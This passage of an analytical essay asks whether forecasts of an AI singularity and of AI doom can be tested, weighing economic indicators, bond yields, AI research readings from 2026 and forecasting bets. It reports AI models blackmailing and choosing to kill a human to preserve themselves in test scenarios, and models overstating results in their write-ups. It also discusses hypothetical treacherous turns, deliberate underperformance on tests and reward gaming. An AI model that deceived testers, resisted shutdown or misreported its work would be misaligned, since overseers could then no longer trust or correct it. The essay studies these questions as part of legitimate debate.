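Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the steps in a process and nobody can speed up the rest, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. But researchers can move to the steps where they are still needed. In Tadepalli's model, once AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, unlimited computing power would raise research output to about 370 times what the humans could produce alone. The model assumes that extra work on one task can partly make up for too little work on another. If extra work can't compensate at all, the limit is ten times, the same as Thorstad's. The possible speedup therefore depends heavily on how well one kind of research can substitute for another, and there is little evidence on that.

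Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. His examples include weather prediction and chess, where programs have gained Elo rating points at a roughly constant rate. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's ratio of expected wins to losses against a fixed opponent by ten, so steady growth in rating is exponential growth in that ratio. Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially therefore depends on the measure. This is a problem for Thorstad's argument, and equally for any claim that intelligence will "accelerate" that doesn't specify a scale.

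Thorstad's reply to Chalmers doesn't depend on the scale. To support the idea that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines, Chalmers compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one moment, very early in computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. An explosion needs the relation to hold through many rounds of improvement. The same objection applies to the estimates from 2026, since a loop strong enough this year may weaken later. Tadepalli's model assumes that its exponents stay constant at every level of technology.

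Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis unsupported and thinks its falsity "should be uncontroversial". Neither judgement would make sense if the hypothesis were empty, because data such as drug approvals and transistor counts can't be evidence against a claim that fits every outcome.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looks for signs in the economy as a whole. He defines a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. He argues that fast computers don't guarantee this, because an economy also needs food, energy and labour. The outcome depends on how easily computers and software can replace everything else. If they can't do so easily, the parts of the economy that improve slowly will hold back the rest.

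He simulated an economy in which they can. The number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 1.25. (An elasticity above 1 means that when capital becomes cheaper relative to labour, businesses replace so much labour that capital's share of income rises.) Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes enormous after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrinks, but their wages still soar.

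A country approaching a singularity should show several signs, six of which Nordhaus checked in American data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since kept three of the six and added new ones.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result in 2017 | Reading on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: about 1 | Dropped as hard to measure |
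| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Neutral |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Positive, but a century or so from the critical level | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio had slowly fallen | Dropped, because it might rise or fall |
| Computers and software become a larger part of capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
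| Productivity growth that official figures miss shows up in other industries | Negative | Dropped as hard to measure |

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. They were shifting slightly away from them, which slowed growth in consumption by about 0.1% a year. He concluded that the singularity was not near. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* discusses an earlier version of the tests and counts four of its six predictions as rejected, because the trends went the wrong way. The predictions in that version included faster wage growth, which hadn't happened.

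Nordhaus's hundred-year estimates are weaker than his tests. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives 80% of income. Capital's share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, which would bring it to 80% around 2100. But this projection assumes a constant rate of increase in a process that is supposed to accelerate, and he calls the exercise "primitive". In *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the tests, one commenter took them as evidence against a singularity soon, but still gave an early one a meaningful probability. The commenter put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at perhaps under 50%.

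The two indicators graded as "strong evidence" in 2026 were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both had been rising for decades and continued to rise. Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares each indicator with simulated histories in which its earlier trend stopped in 2010, and grades it as strong if it is higher than 95% of them, so an indicator can earn that grade just by continuing its earlier trend. Six of the twelve indicators were neutral, including growth in output and productivity, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation.

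The Stanford researchers were right to drop the test of capital relative to output, which has a different fault. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise as machines multiplied. The researchers think it might rise at first but would fall once each machine produced more.

### How much warning would growth give?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a criterion in 2018 for separating two kinds of singularity. He calls the takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be fast by ordinary standards. Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, while at 3% a year doubling takes more than 23 years.

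Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets a higher threshold, defining explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% a year, which doubles output in about 2.6 years. Nordhaus's 20% threshold is close to Christiano's four-year doubling. The choice of threshold hardly matters, because ordinary annual growth is far below all three.

Someone who expects a slow takeoff should expect economic statistics to give years of warning. For output to double over the four years to the end of 2031, for instance, growth would have to average 19% a year from the start of 2028. Someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks the economy may look ordinary until very shortly before the singularity. Ordinary growth is then no evidence against their thesis, but a four-year doubling before the singularity would refute it. They have to look for earlier signs elsewhere,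 for example in the research loop.

### What interest rates can show

Another test uses what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expect either extinction or very fast growth have less reason to save. Extinction would make savings useless, and in a boom everyone would be richer later anyway. Lenders would then demand higher interest, and borrowers would be willing to pay it. In the simplest version,

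real interest rate = impatience + yearly extinction risk + curvature × growth.

"Real" means after inflation, impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and growth is growth in what people consume. Curvature measures how quickly people value extra money less as they get richer. If curvature is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

With impatience at 1% a year, curvature at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if people expect 10% growth, or if they expect 2% growth and an 8% chance of extinction every year. The test can therefore show that people expect either a catastrophe or a utopia, but not which one.

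A forecaster who gives catastrophe and utopia equal chances can't say which is coming, but can say that investors who shared this view would push interest rates up. That helps answer the charge that singularity predictions are empty. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) developed the argument into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

In their original essay, they observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Either transformative AI was probably a long way off, they thought, or markets were badly underestimating it. The second possibility leaves believers a way out, but an expensive one to hold without acting on it. If the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years rose from 3% to 11%, its price would fall by about 89%, and anyone who had bet against it would make a fortune. (They would have to collect before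 the extinction, so other investors would need to come round in time.)

The test is also much less sensitive if investors think very fast growth is possible but unlikely. Suppose they give 10% growth a one in ten chance and otherwise expect 2%. Average expected growth is then 2.8%, and the simple formula gives a rate of 3.8% instead of 3%. Many other things could move rates by that much. Uncertainty can also push rates down, because people who are unsure how they will fare may save more.

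Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean either more of the goods people already have or new goods that nobody can buy yet. Someone with three cars may not care about a fourth, but someone who expects an expensive treatment for ageing in 2045 has a strong reason to save. The psychology is also in doubt, because people who fear extinction may still plan for the futures in which they survive, the only ones in which their plans matter.

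*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) measures how yields on American government bonds moved after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If such releases made investors expect one of the extremes, the simple formula implies that yields should have risen. Instead they fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

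To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of the date, yields rarely fell as much around the random dates as around the real releases, even after allowing for the number of bonds tested. Over 30 days the evidence was weaker. They also divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus had moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date closer, and showed no significant change around the other 13.

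In the standard model, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be an odd response to signs of faster progress, but there are other explanations for the lower yields. AI might enrich people who already own a lot and save much of what they gain, which would increase demand for safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions whether lower yields mean lower expected growth. One of its contributors, Howard Kung, and his colleagues have argued that good news about AI makes government bonds safer by improving the government's finances.

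*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. It is hard to see why yields would respond so differently under the simple formula.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. Their evidence counts against the idea that bond markets ignore AI, but it doesn't show that investors expect a singularity. Under the original test, that expectation should have raised interest rates, and they fell. If higher and lower rates both counted in favour of a singularity, the test would be empty.

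In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the level of the real yield on ten-year government bonds as "mild evidence" of a transformation, because it was elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. A rate of 11% would be far outside that range. Investors as a group were evidently not planning for 10% growth or an 8% yearly risk of extinction over the next decade.

### Signs that it isn't coming

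In 2007 Vinge gave a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* He still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome short of a disaster, but he described how it might fail to happen. People might never work out how to write the software. Ever larger projects would then collapse, some so badly that their owners had to abandon them. Buyers would lose interest in faster chips that nobody could use properly, manufacturers would stop improving them, and Moore's law would end even though physics allowed it to continue.

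This list is useful because it names things that should go wrong well before anyone gives up on the singularity. By 2026, the opposite had mostly happened. Tadepalli cites METR's finding that the length of software and research tasks that leading AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months. There is also little sign that companies have lost interest in faster chips.

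Vinge also described what might happen if the singularity did not occur. Humanity might destroy itself in a nuclear war, go through repeated disasters and recoveries, or enjoy a long golden age of gradual improvement. Since a catastrophe or a very good world could come without a singularity, people will need to check how either one came about before counting it as a successful prediction by Good or Vinge.

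### Readings from late 2026

Several recent measurements are relevant to these questions. The figures for the American economy come from Axios and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, both in November 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development its model Claude was leading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently invented and the models hadn't seen. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December, the forum writer djbinder counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved.

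| Reading | Result | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| US economic growth, third quarter | 4.3% annual rate | No economic singularity yet |
| US output per hour, third quarter | Up 2.1% in a year | No economic singularity yet |
| Anthropic's research led by Claude | 26% in August, under 1% in February | A strengthening research loop |
| Inventing a training method | Two models achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain | A bottleneck in original research |
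| Famous mathematical problems | 32 solved in six months, against a previous record of four in a year | Superhuman ability, at least in mathematics |

Growth of 4.3% is fast for the United States but far below 19%. Some of it came from companies' spending on AI, which isn't the same as AI making the economy more productive. Growth in output per hour was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. These results are evidence against the view that explosive growth has already begun, but they are weak evidence about 2035. People who expect a singularity then and people who never expect one would both have predicted an ordinary economy in 2026, so the likelihood ratio between the two views is close to 1.

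Claude's share of Anthropic's research is better evidence about the loop, because the share should rise early if an explosion is coming. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans still supervised the work. Bottlenecks could also still limit research output. If Claude's leading 26% of the work meant that it could do 26% of the tasks, then in Tadepalli's model even unlimited computing power could raise research output to only slightly more than double.

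Epoch AI's test suggests the opposite. The two models had thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and still fell far short of the human method. They also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from invention. If AI can do most of the routine work in a laboratory but has few good ideas of its own, humans will remain the bottleneck that Thorstad describes.

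The mathematical results make it difficult to argue that AI can't have original ideas at all. Anyone who thought machines would stay below the best human mathematicians for decades was wrong. But a computer can check a proof, whereas AI research requires training large models to find out whether ideas work, which takes time and computing power. We'd therefore expect rapid progress in mathematics if an intelligence explosion were near, but also if AI were just much better at problems whose answers are easy to check.

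More data on AI research would help distinguish those possibilities. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Tadepalli calculates that learning the rate of efficiency progress would alone remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion will happen. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

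## Are claims about superintelligence shielded from contrary evidence?

Measurements of AI research can show whether superhuman machines are getting closer, but they reveal little about what such machines would want. Some pessimists think they know. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had given up hope earlier. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, that announced "death with dignity" as the institute's new strategy, on the grounds that humanity obviously wasn't going to work out how to give machines the right goals.

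Critics complain that no evidence could change the pessimists' minds about superintelligence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book makes an extraordinary claim and supports it with "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the fullest version of this charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, which builds tools for automating work, and their essay begins by acknowledging that critics say the company's work will destroy the world. They therefore have a motive to find the pessimists wrong, which is a reason to check their arguments but doesn't make those arguments weaker.

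### The charge against the pessimists

Companies train AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the billions of numbers inside a model so that its output scores better. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and happened to give us a taste for ice cream. They think training likewise gives a machine preferences that make it behave well enough during training but differently once it has more power. They call these preferences "practically impossible to predict" and think they are almost certain to conflict with ours.

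Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about today's training methods should predict something about today's models. They call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligences. They don't ask for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, which would be unreasonable. In the book's main chapter on the subject, they found an 800-word dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and almost no research on real models.

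The book's online appendix lists six kinds of real AI misbehaviour. They include a model that used blackmail, models that, in an invented scenario, chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say a theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that it is rare and all distinctly human, since people also blackmail and cheat, and Hitler was a person.

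That answer is weaker than it sounds, because language models learn from so much human writing that almost anything they do will resemble something a person has done. If every kind of misbehaviour counts as human, the theory of "human drives" has the same fault that Barnett and colleagues find in the theory of alien ones. S.K., who wrote a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, offers a case that does look alien, in which the model GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be much comfort, since humans have committed genocide.

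Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of discounting friendly behaviour. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's claim to be friendly is "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because its makers trained it until it said so. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would make any kindness suspicious. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office may be generous or trying to poison everyone, but we don't take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence.

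Barnett and colleagues' last complaint is about the pessimists' record. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about AI long before language models existed, but they didn't foresee those models or predict that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly. According to Barnett and colleagues, the two have answered each piece of awkward evidence by saying that their theory was compatible with it all along. Barnett and colleagues think "the result is the same" whether the two are reinterpreting their old claims or the claims were always vague enough to fit anything.

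Revising a claim after it fails is different from making a claim that could never fail. If an old claim ruled out friendly models as capable as today's, it was falsifiable and false, and its supporters then changed it to rescue it. If it never ruled them out, it was empty on that point from the start. To find out which, we'd have to compare what the pessimists wrote before language models with what they write now, and the essay quotes only the recent book.

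### When is good behaviour evidence?

Suppose a machine is either friendly or hostile, and a friendly one passes every safety test. The less often a hostile machine would also pass, the stronger a pass is as evidence of friendliness. The numbers here are invented, and the second row assumes that a hostile machine has an independent chance of failing each test.

| If the machine is hostile | Likelihood ratio for "friendly" after one pass | After 100 passes |
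|---|---|---|
| It can't hide its aims, and fails half of all tests | 2 to 1 | about 10^30 to 1 |
| It hides them, but slips in 5% of tests | 1.05 to 1 | 169 to 1 |
| There is a 20% chance that it never slips, and otherwise it slips in 5% of tests | 1.04 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| It never slips | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Good behaviour in tests is evidence that a machine is safe unless a hostile machine would certainly behave just as well. If a hostile machine might occasionally slip, a single pass is weak evidence and a long run of passes can be strong evidence. But even a small chance of perfect deception limits what any number of tests can show. If there is a 20% chance that a hostile machine never slips, a run of a million passes is at most five times as likely from a safe machine as from a hostile one.

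If 100 passes together favour friendliness by 4.9 to 1, a tester who began with even odds would be 83% confident that the machine was friendly. A tester who began 99% sure that it was hostile would still be 95% sure. The starting probability also matters in the cookie example. A poisoner is about as likely as a generous colleague to offer a cookie, so the offer is hardly evidence of either motive. We eat the cookie because experience has taught us that very few people poison their colleagues. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences, so Barnett and colleagues need a reason to start from a low probability of hostility, just as Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to start from a high one.

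Both sides look for that reason in how training works. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They consider gradient descent more like the learning in a brain. Through such learning, a child who grows up where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that programmers choose a scoring rule and a rule for updating the network, both simple enough to fit into DNA, and see what works, rather than choosing each adjustment themselves.

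At least this part of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is open to evidence, because the dispute is about present methods. Researchers can train present models towards some aim and then observe them in unfamiliar situations. If the models' behaviour almost always stayed close to the aim, that would count against the theory.

They also can't count misbehaviour as evidence of hostility while giving good behaviour no weight. Suppose a hostile model does something alarming on 2% of days and a friendly one on 1%. An alarming day then favours hostility by 2 to 1, so a quiet day must favour friendliness, though only by about 1.01 to 1 (0.99/0.98). If the days are independent, a hundred quiet ones favour it by about 2.8 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares stay within this rule when they write "not very much evidence", but someone who cited the six kinds of misbehaviour and gave quiet days no weight would break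 it.

### Sceptical theists

Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares the idea of a hostile machine that never reveals its hostility to an earlier idea in theology. The paper, published in a philosophy journal in 2015, replies to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

One traditional argument against the existence of God starts from suffering that seems to serve no purpose. The philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a deer that dies unseen in a forest fire. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. This suffering doesn't seem to serve any such good, so it probably doesn't, and God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems pointless" to "is pointless" because they think humans know too little about good and evil to judge, and that God may have reasons we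 can't understand.

Critics of Bostrom proposed a similar inference from appearance to reality, in which engineers would keep a new AI in a sealed simulation, test it many times and release it only if it seemed benevolent. Bostrom answered that an unfriendly AI, if clever enough, would behave well until people could no longer stop it, which he calls the treacherous turn. It might conceal some of its abilities, or even let its programmers shut it down if it calculated that they would then build a similar AI with the same goals. As in the theological case, the mind is so far above ours that we can't trust what its conduct seems to show.

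Such doubts are a problem because they spread to other beliefs. If God may have unknown reasons for allowing a child to suffer, God may also have unknown reasons for deceiving us about other things, and it becomes hard to say what we can rely on. With AI, the doubt spreads from a machine's aims to its abilities. Engineers may conclude from a model's poor test results that it is too weak to be dangerous, but it might have done badly on purpose. Someone who takes this possibility seriously has to suspect machines that are already in use.

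Danaher thinks this spreading doubt could support either of two opposite conclusions. It may reduce the pessimists' position to absurdity, or it may be another reason to agree with them, since people who can't tell a safe machine from a dangerous one should perhaps stop building both. He is sympathetic to the pessimists and says he wants to "debug" their argument. He thinks legitimate worries about AI can easily survive the criticism.

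The comparison with God has limits, because engineers can examine a machine's internal workings, control what it knows, run thousands of copies, and study earlier models that were worse at lying. Each of these methods makes it less likely that a hostile machine would pass every test. The doubt also need not apply to every program, since deception takes skill that simple programs, such as those in pocket calculators, lack. It is most serious when testers can't tell whether a machine is skilled enough to deceive them.

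Current models are sometimes caught misbehaving, as the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were. This is some evidence that misbehaving models still make mistakes that expose them, though we wouldn't know about any that avoided detection.

### The pessimists' replies

Defenders of the pessimists reply that falsifiability is symmetric, because a theory can be tested only against a rival that predicts something different. Suppose pessimists and optimists both expect powerful, general AI to behave well for as long as people can control it, and disagree only about what it will do afterwards. No earlier evidence can favour either side, so if the pessimists' theory is untestable for now, the optimists' is too. Critics who conclude that the pessimists are wrong because their theory is unfalsifiable would have to conclude the same about the optimists.

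This is right about likelihood ratios, but it changes the meaning of "falsifiable". Popper's falsifiability isn't symmetric, since a singularity would refute the claim that none will ever happen, but nothing could refute the claim that one will happen some day. "Indistinguishable" would be a better word for two theories that agree about everything so far.

The symmetry is also a problem for the pessimists. If the two theories have agreed about every observation so far, no observation can have moved anyone from even odds between them to near-certainty of doom. That confidence has to come from the starting probabilities, and so from arguments. A commenter on the forum copy argued that logical arguments are valid evidence about machines that don't exist yet, and that it is silly to answer them with "there's no empirical evidence". That answer is silly, but a conclusion is only as secure as its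 premises. If an argument needs five independent premises and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only 59%.

Defenders also say that the pessimists did make testable claims, but in arguments with a different group. Many people used to think that general AI was impossible in our lifetimes, or that it would remain a passive tool rather than act as an agent. The pessimists disagreed, and events have supported them on both points.

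Suppose someone starts with equal confidence in three views. Doubters give general, agent-like AI a 10% chance of appearing by a certain date, while pessimists and optimists both give it 80%. If it appears by then, confidence in the doubters falls from 33% to 6%, and confidence in each of the other views rises to 47%. It is then reasonable to worry more than before, because the pessimists are more likely to be right. But the optimists have gained just as much, so the AI's appearance is no evidence about which of the two is right.

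The size of that gain is also open to dispute. Another commenter on the essay denied that the pessimists deserve credit for predicting how today's models misbehave, because researchers had seen such behaviour years before the Machine Intelligence Research Institute existed. In a 1998 experiment, programmers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. If specialists already knew about this kind of behaviour, predicting it is little evidence of special insight.

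Another reply is that the decisive claims are about a threshold that no AI has crossed. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a time "before", when an AI is too weak to kill us or resist correction, from a time "after", when it would succeed if it tried. People can test their ideas only in the "before" period, but those ideas have to work on the first attempt in the "after" period. S.K. adds that no known model could survive without people, so a model that wiped us out now would gain nothing. A model that understood this might behave well whatever its aims were.

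Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp threshold. They compare AI to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can notice problems and correct them, and they credit this process with making models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. S.K. answers with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which an AI company also improves its models step by step, but one model goes wrong during training and nobody notices because researchers can't read its reasoning.

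The threshold reply is logically sound. A hundred children can skate across a frozen lake without showing that it would hold a lorry. But people who warn the lorry driver can measure the ice, and the pessimists should likewise name the abilities that they think would make a takeover possible. Otherwise they can dismiss every harmless new model as not yet powerful enough, and the threshold will be as untestable as "some day". They could also predict what should happen before the threshold is reached, for instance that models will behave worse when they think nobody is watching, and that the difference will grow as they become more capable. Barnett and colleagues should expect developers to keep reducing that difference.

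Some pessimists resist this request, saying that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. This is sometimes true. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in 10^18. Physicists can be this confident because they have observed enormous numbers of similar atoms, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. People who can predict an endpoint can also usually predict something earlier. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will be next week.

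### Magic and "if and then"

Optimists can shield their claims too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned about this in his 2017 essay "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI". He imagines showing a modern phone to Isaac Newton, who would see it shine without fire, play music and take pictures. Because Newton would have no idea how it worked, he would have no idea what it couldn't do. He might think it would work forever, as a prism does, and never guess that it needed charging. He might also wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks argues that once we imagine a technology so advanced that we can't distinguish it from magic, we no longer know its limits, and nobody can refute what we say about it.

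The promise that a superintelligence will cure every disease is often shielded from contrary evidence. If someone objects that clinical trials take years, the optimist can say that a superintelligence will find a way round them. If a very capable AI arrives and people still get ill, the optimist can say that it wasn't a superintelligence. Pessimists do the same when they answer every proposed safeguard by saying that something so clever would get past it.

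Brooks's warning doesn't apply to everything said about superintelligence, because some people name limits on it, such as the speed of light. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 essay that powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He took into account that experiments on living things take time, however clever the experimenter is. His forecast is optimistic, but events could show it to be wrong.

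Barnett and colleagues' own optimism needs the same scrutiny. They think developers can make AI safe by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them. This method counts as successful if developers correct a model that misbehaves, and even more successful if the model never misbehaves. To make their claim falsifiable, they would have to say what would count as failure short of a catastrophe, such as the same fault returning in several generations of models after developers had tried to remove it.

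The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described another way in which speculation escapes scrutiny, in "If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics" (2007). A writer begins by supposing that *if* we could ever stop people ageing, *then* we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That is harmless, but by the end of the discussion the writer has dropped the "if", treats the possibility as a fact that demands action now, and accuses anyone who doubts that the treatment is coming of complicity in murder. Nordmann thought this took scarce ethical attention away from real problems and wasted it on imaginary ones.

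People can also mistake a conditional probability for an unconditional one. Suppose someone gives superintelligence by 2040 a 30% chance, and thinks that if it arrives there is a 50% chance that it will end ageing. The chance of both is 15%. Someone who writes a whole book about the second question may remember only the 50%, and so may the readers. The same mistake can happen with predictions of extinction.

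Nordmann's argument is compatible with preparing for unlikely futures. People buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down, and a 15% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it. The mistake is to forget that claims about such futures are conditional. The condition is also less remote than it was in 2007, since several forecasters now expect superhuman AI researchers within a year or two.

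### Looking for something to bet on

If two theories differ only about the end, one remedy is to look for a difference that will show up sooner. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the researcher who proposed the four-year doubling test for a slow takeoff, tried this in a long online debate in late 2021. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, with plenty of warning in the economy, while Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps. Both thought that AI might be disastrous, and they had trouble finding any event in the next few years on which they clearly disagreed.

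They eventually found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. A gold medal would therefore favour Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1, while failure to reach gold would favour Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.92/0.84), because both men thought failure more likely.

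In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Both solved five of the six problems and failed on the hardest. A Google system had solved the hardest problem of 2024, but it needed up to three days for some of that year's problems, while contestants get four and a half hours for each set of three. So Yudkowsky won on the medal, and Christiano was right about the hardest problem under contest conditions.

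This bet is a counterexample to the complaint that Yudkowsky never makes clear predictions in advance, but it is a weak test of his theory. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 moves someone from 50% to 67%. The bet also bears only on how suddenly AI improves, so someone who expected sudden jumps and friendly machines would have won it too.

A debate in November 2026 produced a more direct disagreement. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. The two agreed on more than Patel had expected, but Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. The outcome will be evidence for one forecast over the other, favouring Kokotajlo's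 by more than 2.5 to 1 if it happens and Erdil's by more than 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't.

They also made predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. These forecasts should be easy to check. It will be harder to settle their other main disagreement, about how well future AIs would treat us and how much it matters that present ones mostly seem nice.

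### A change of mind

Patel's change of view shows that evidence can change minds in this debate. Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, that earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thought that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that by 2030 AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He called this "a wild claim" that he hadn't believed a couple of months before.

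His earlier scepticism rested on an argument he had made for a year and a half, that models lacked basic learning abilities and were therefore much less useful at work than their test scores suggested. On that view, one would expect them to be of limited help with original research. His view changed mainly because of their progress over three months in fields where a computer can check the answer, above all mathematics, and what he thought that progress implied for AI research. He also cited METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up, which METR made after three months inside the company. Debates on and off his podcast also influenced him.

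The step from mathematics to AI research is the weakest part of his case, because ideas for training models take much longer to check than proofs do. METR's estimate is more direct evidence because it concerns AI research itself, but it is very uncertain.

He kept part of his earlier view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), recorded eleven days later, he discussed a comment from a reader called Jim, who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what the essay described. Patel repeated that the missing learning abilities hold models back, and said that people who think a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work are "totally wrong". But he had changed his mind about how soon AI could improve itself, and he put 2030 in the essay's subtitle, which gave readers a date on which to check his prediction.

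## What can forecasters do with questions that may never be scored?

Unlike Patel, someone who predicts that AI will kill everyone can never be rewarded for being right, and someone who predicts the state of the world in 2100 will learn the result too late to improve at forecasting.

The missing reward can also distort what people say. Many forecasting contests use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives extinction a probability of f, the penalty is f² if humanity survives and (1 − f)² if it doesn't. But nobody would be left to impose the second penalty, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should answer zero, whether they believe the probability is 1% or 90%.

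*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes ordinary forecasting tournaments as badly suited to questions that may never be scored, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and early events that can stand in for distant ones are hard to find.

### Vague words and distant dates

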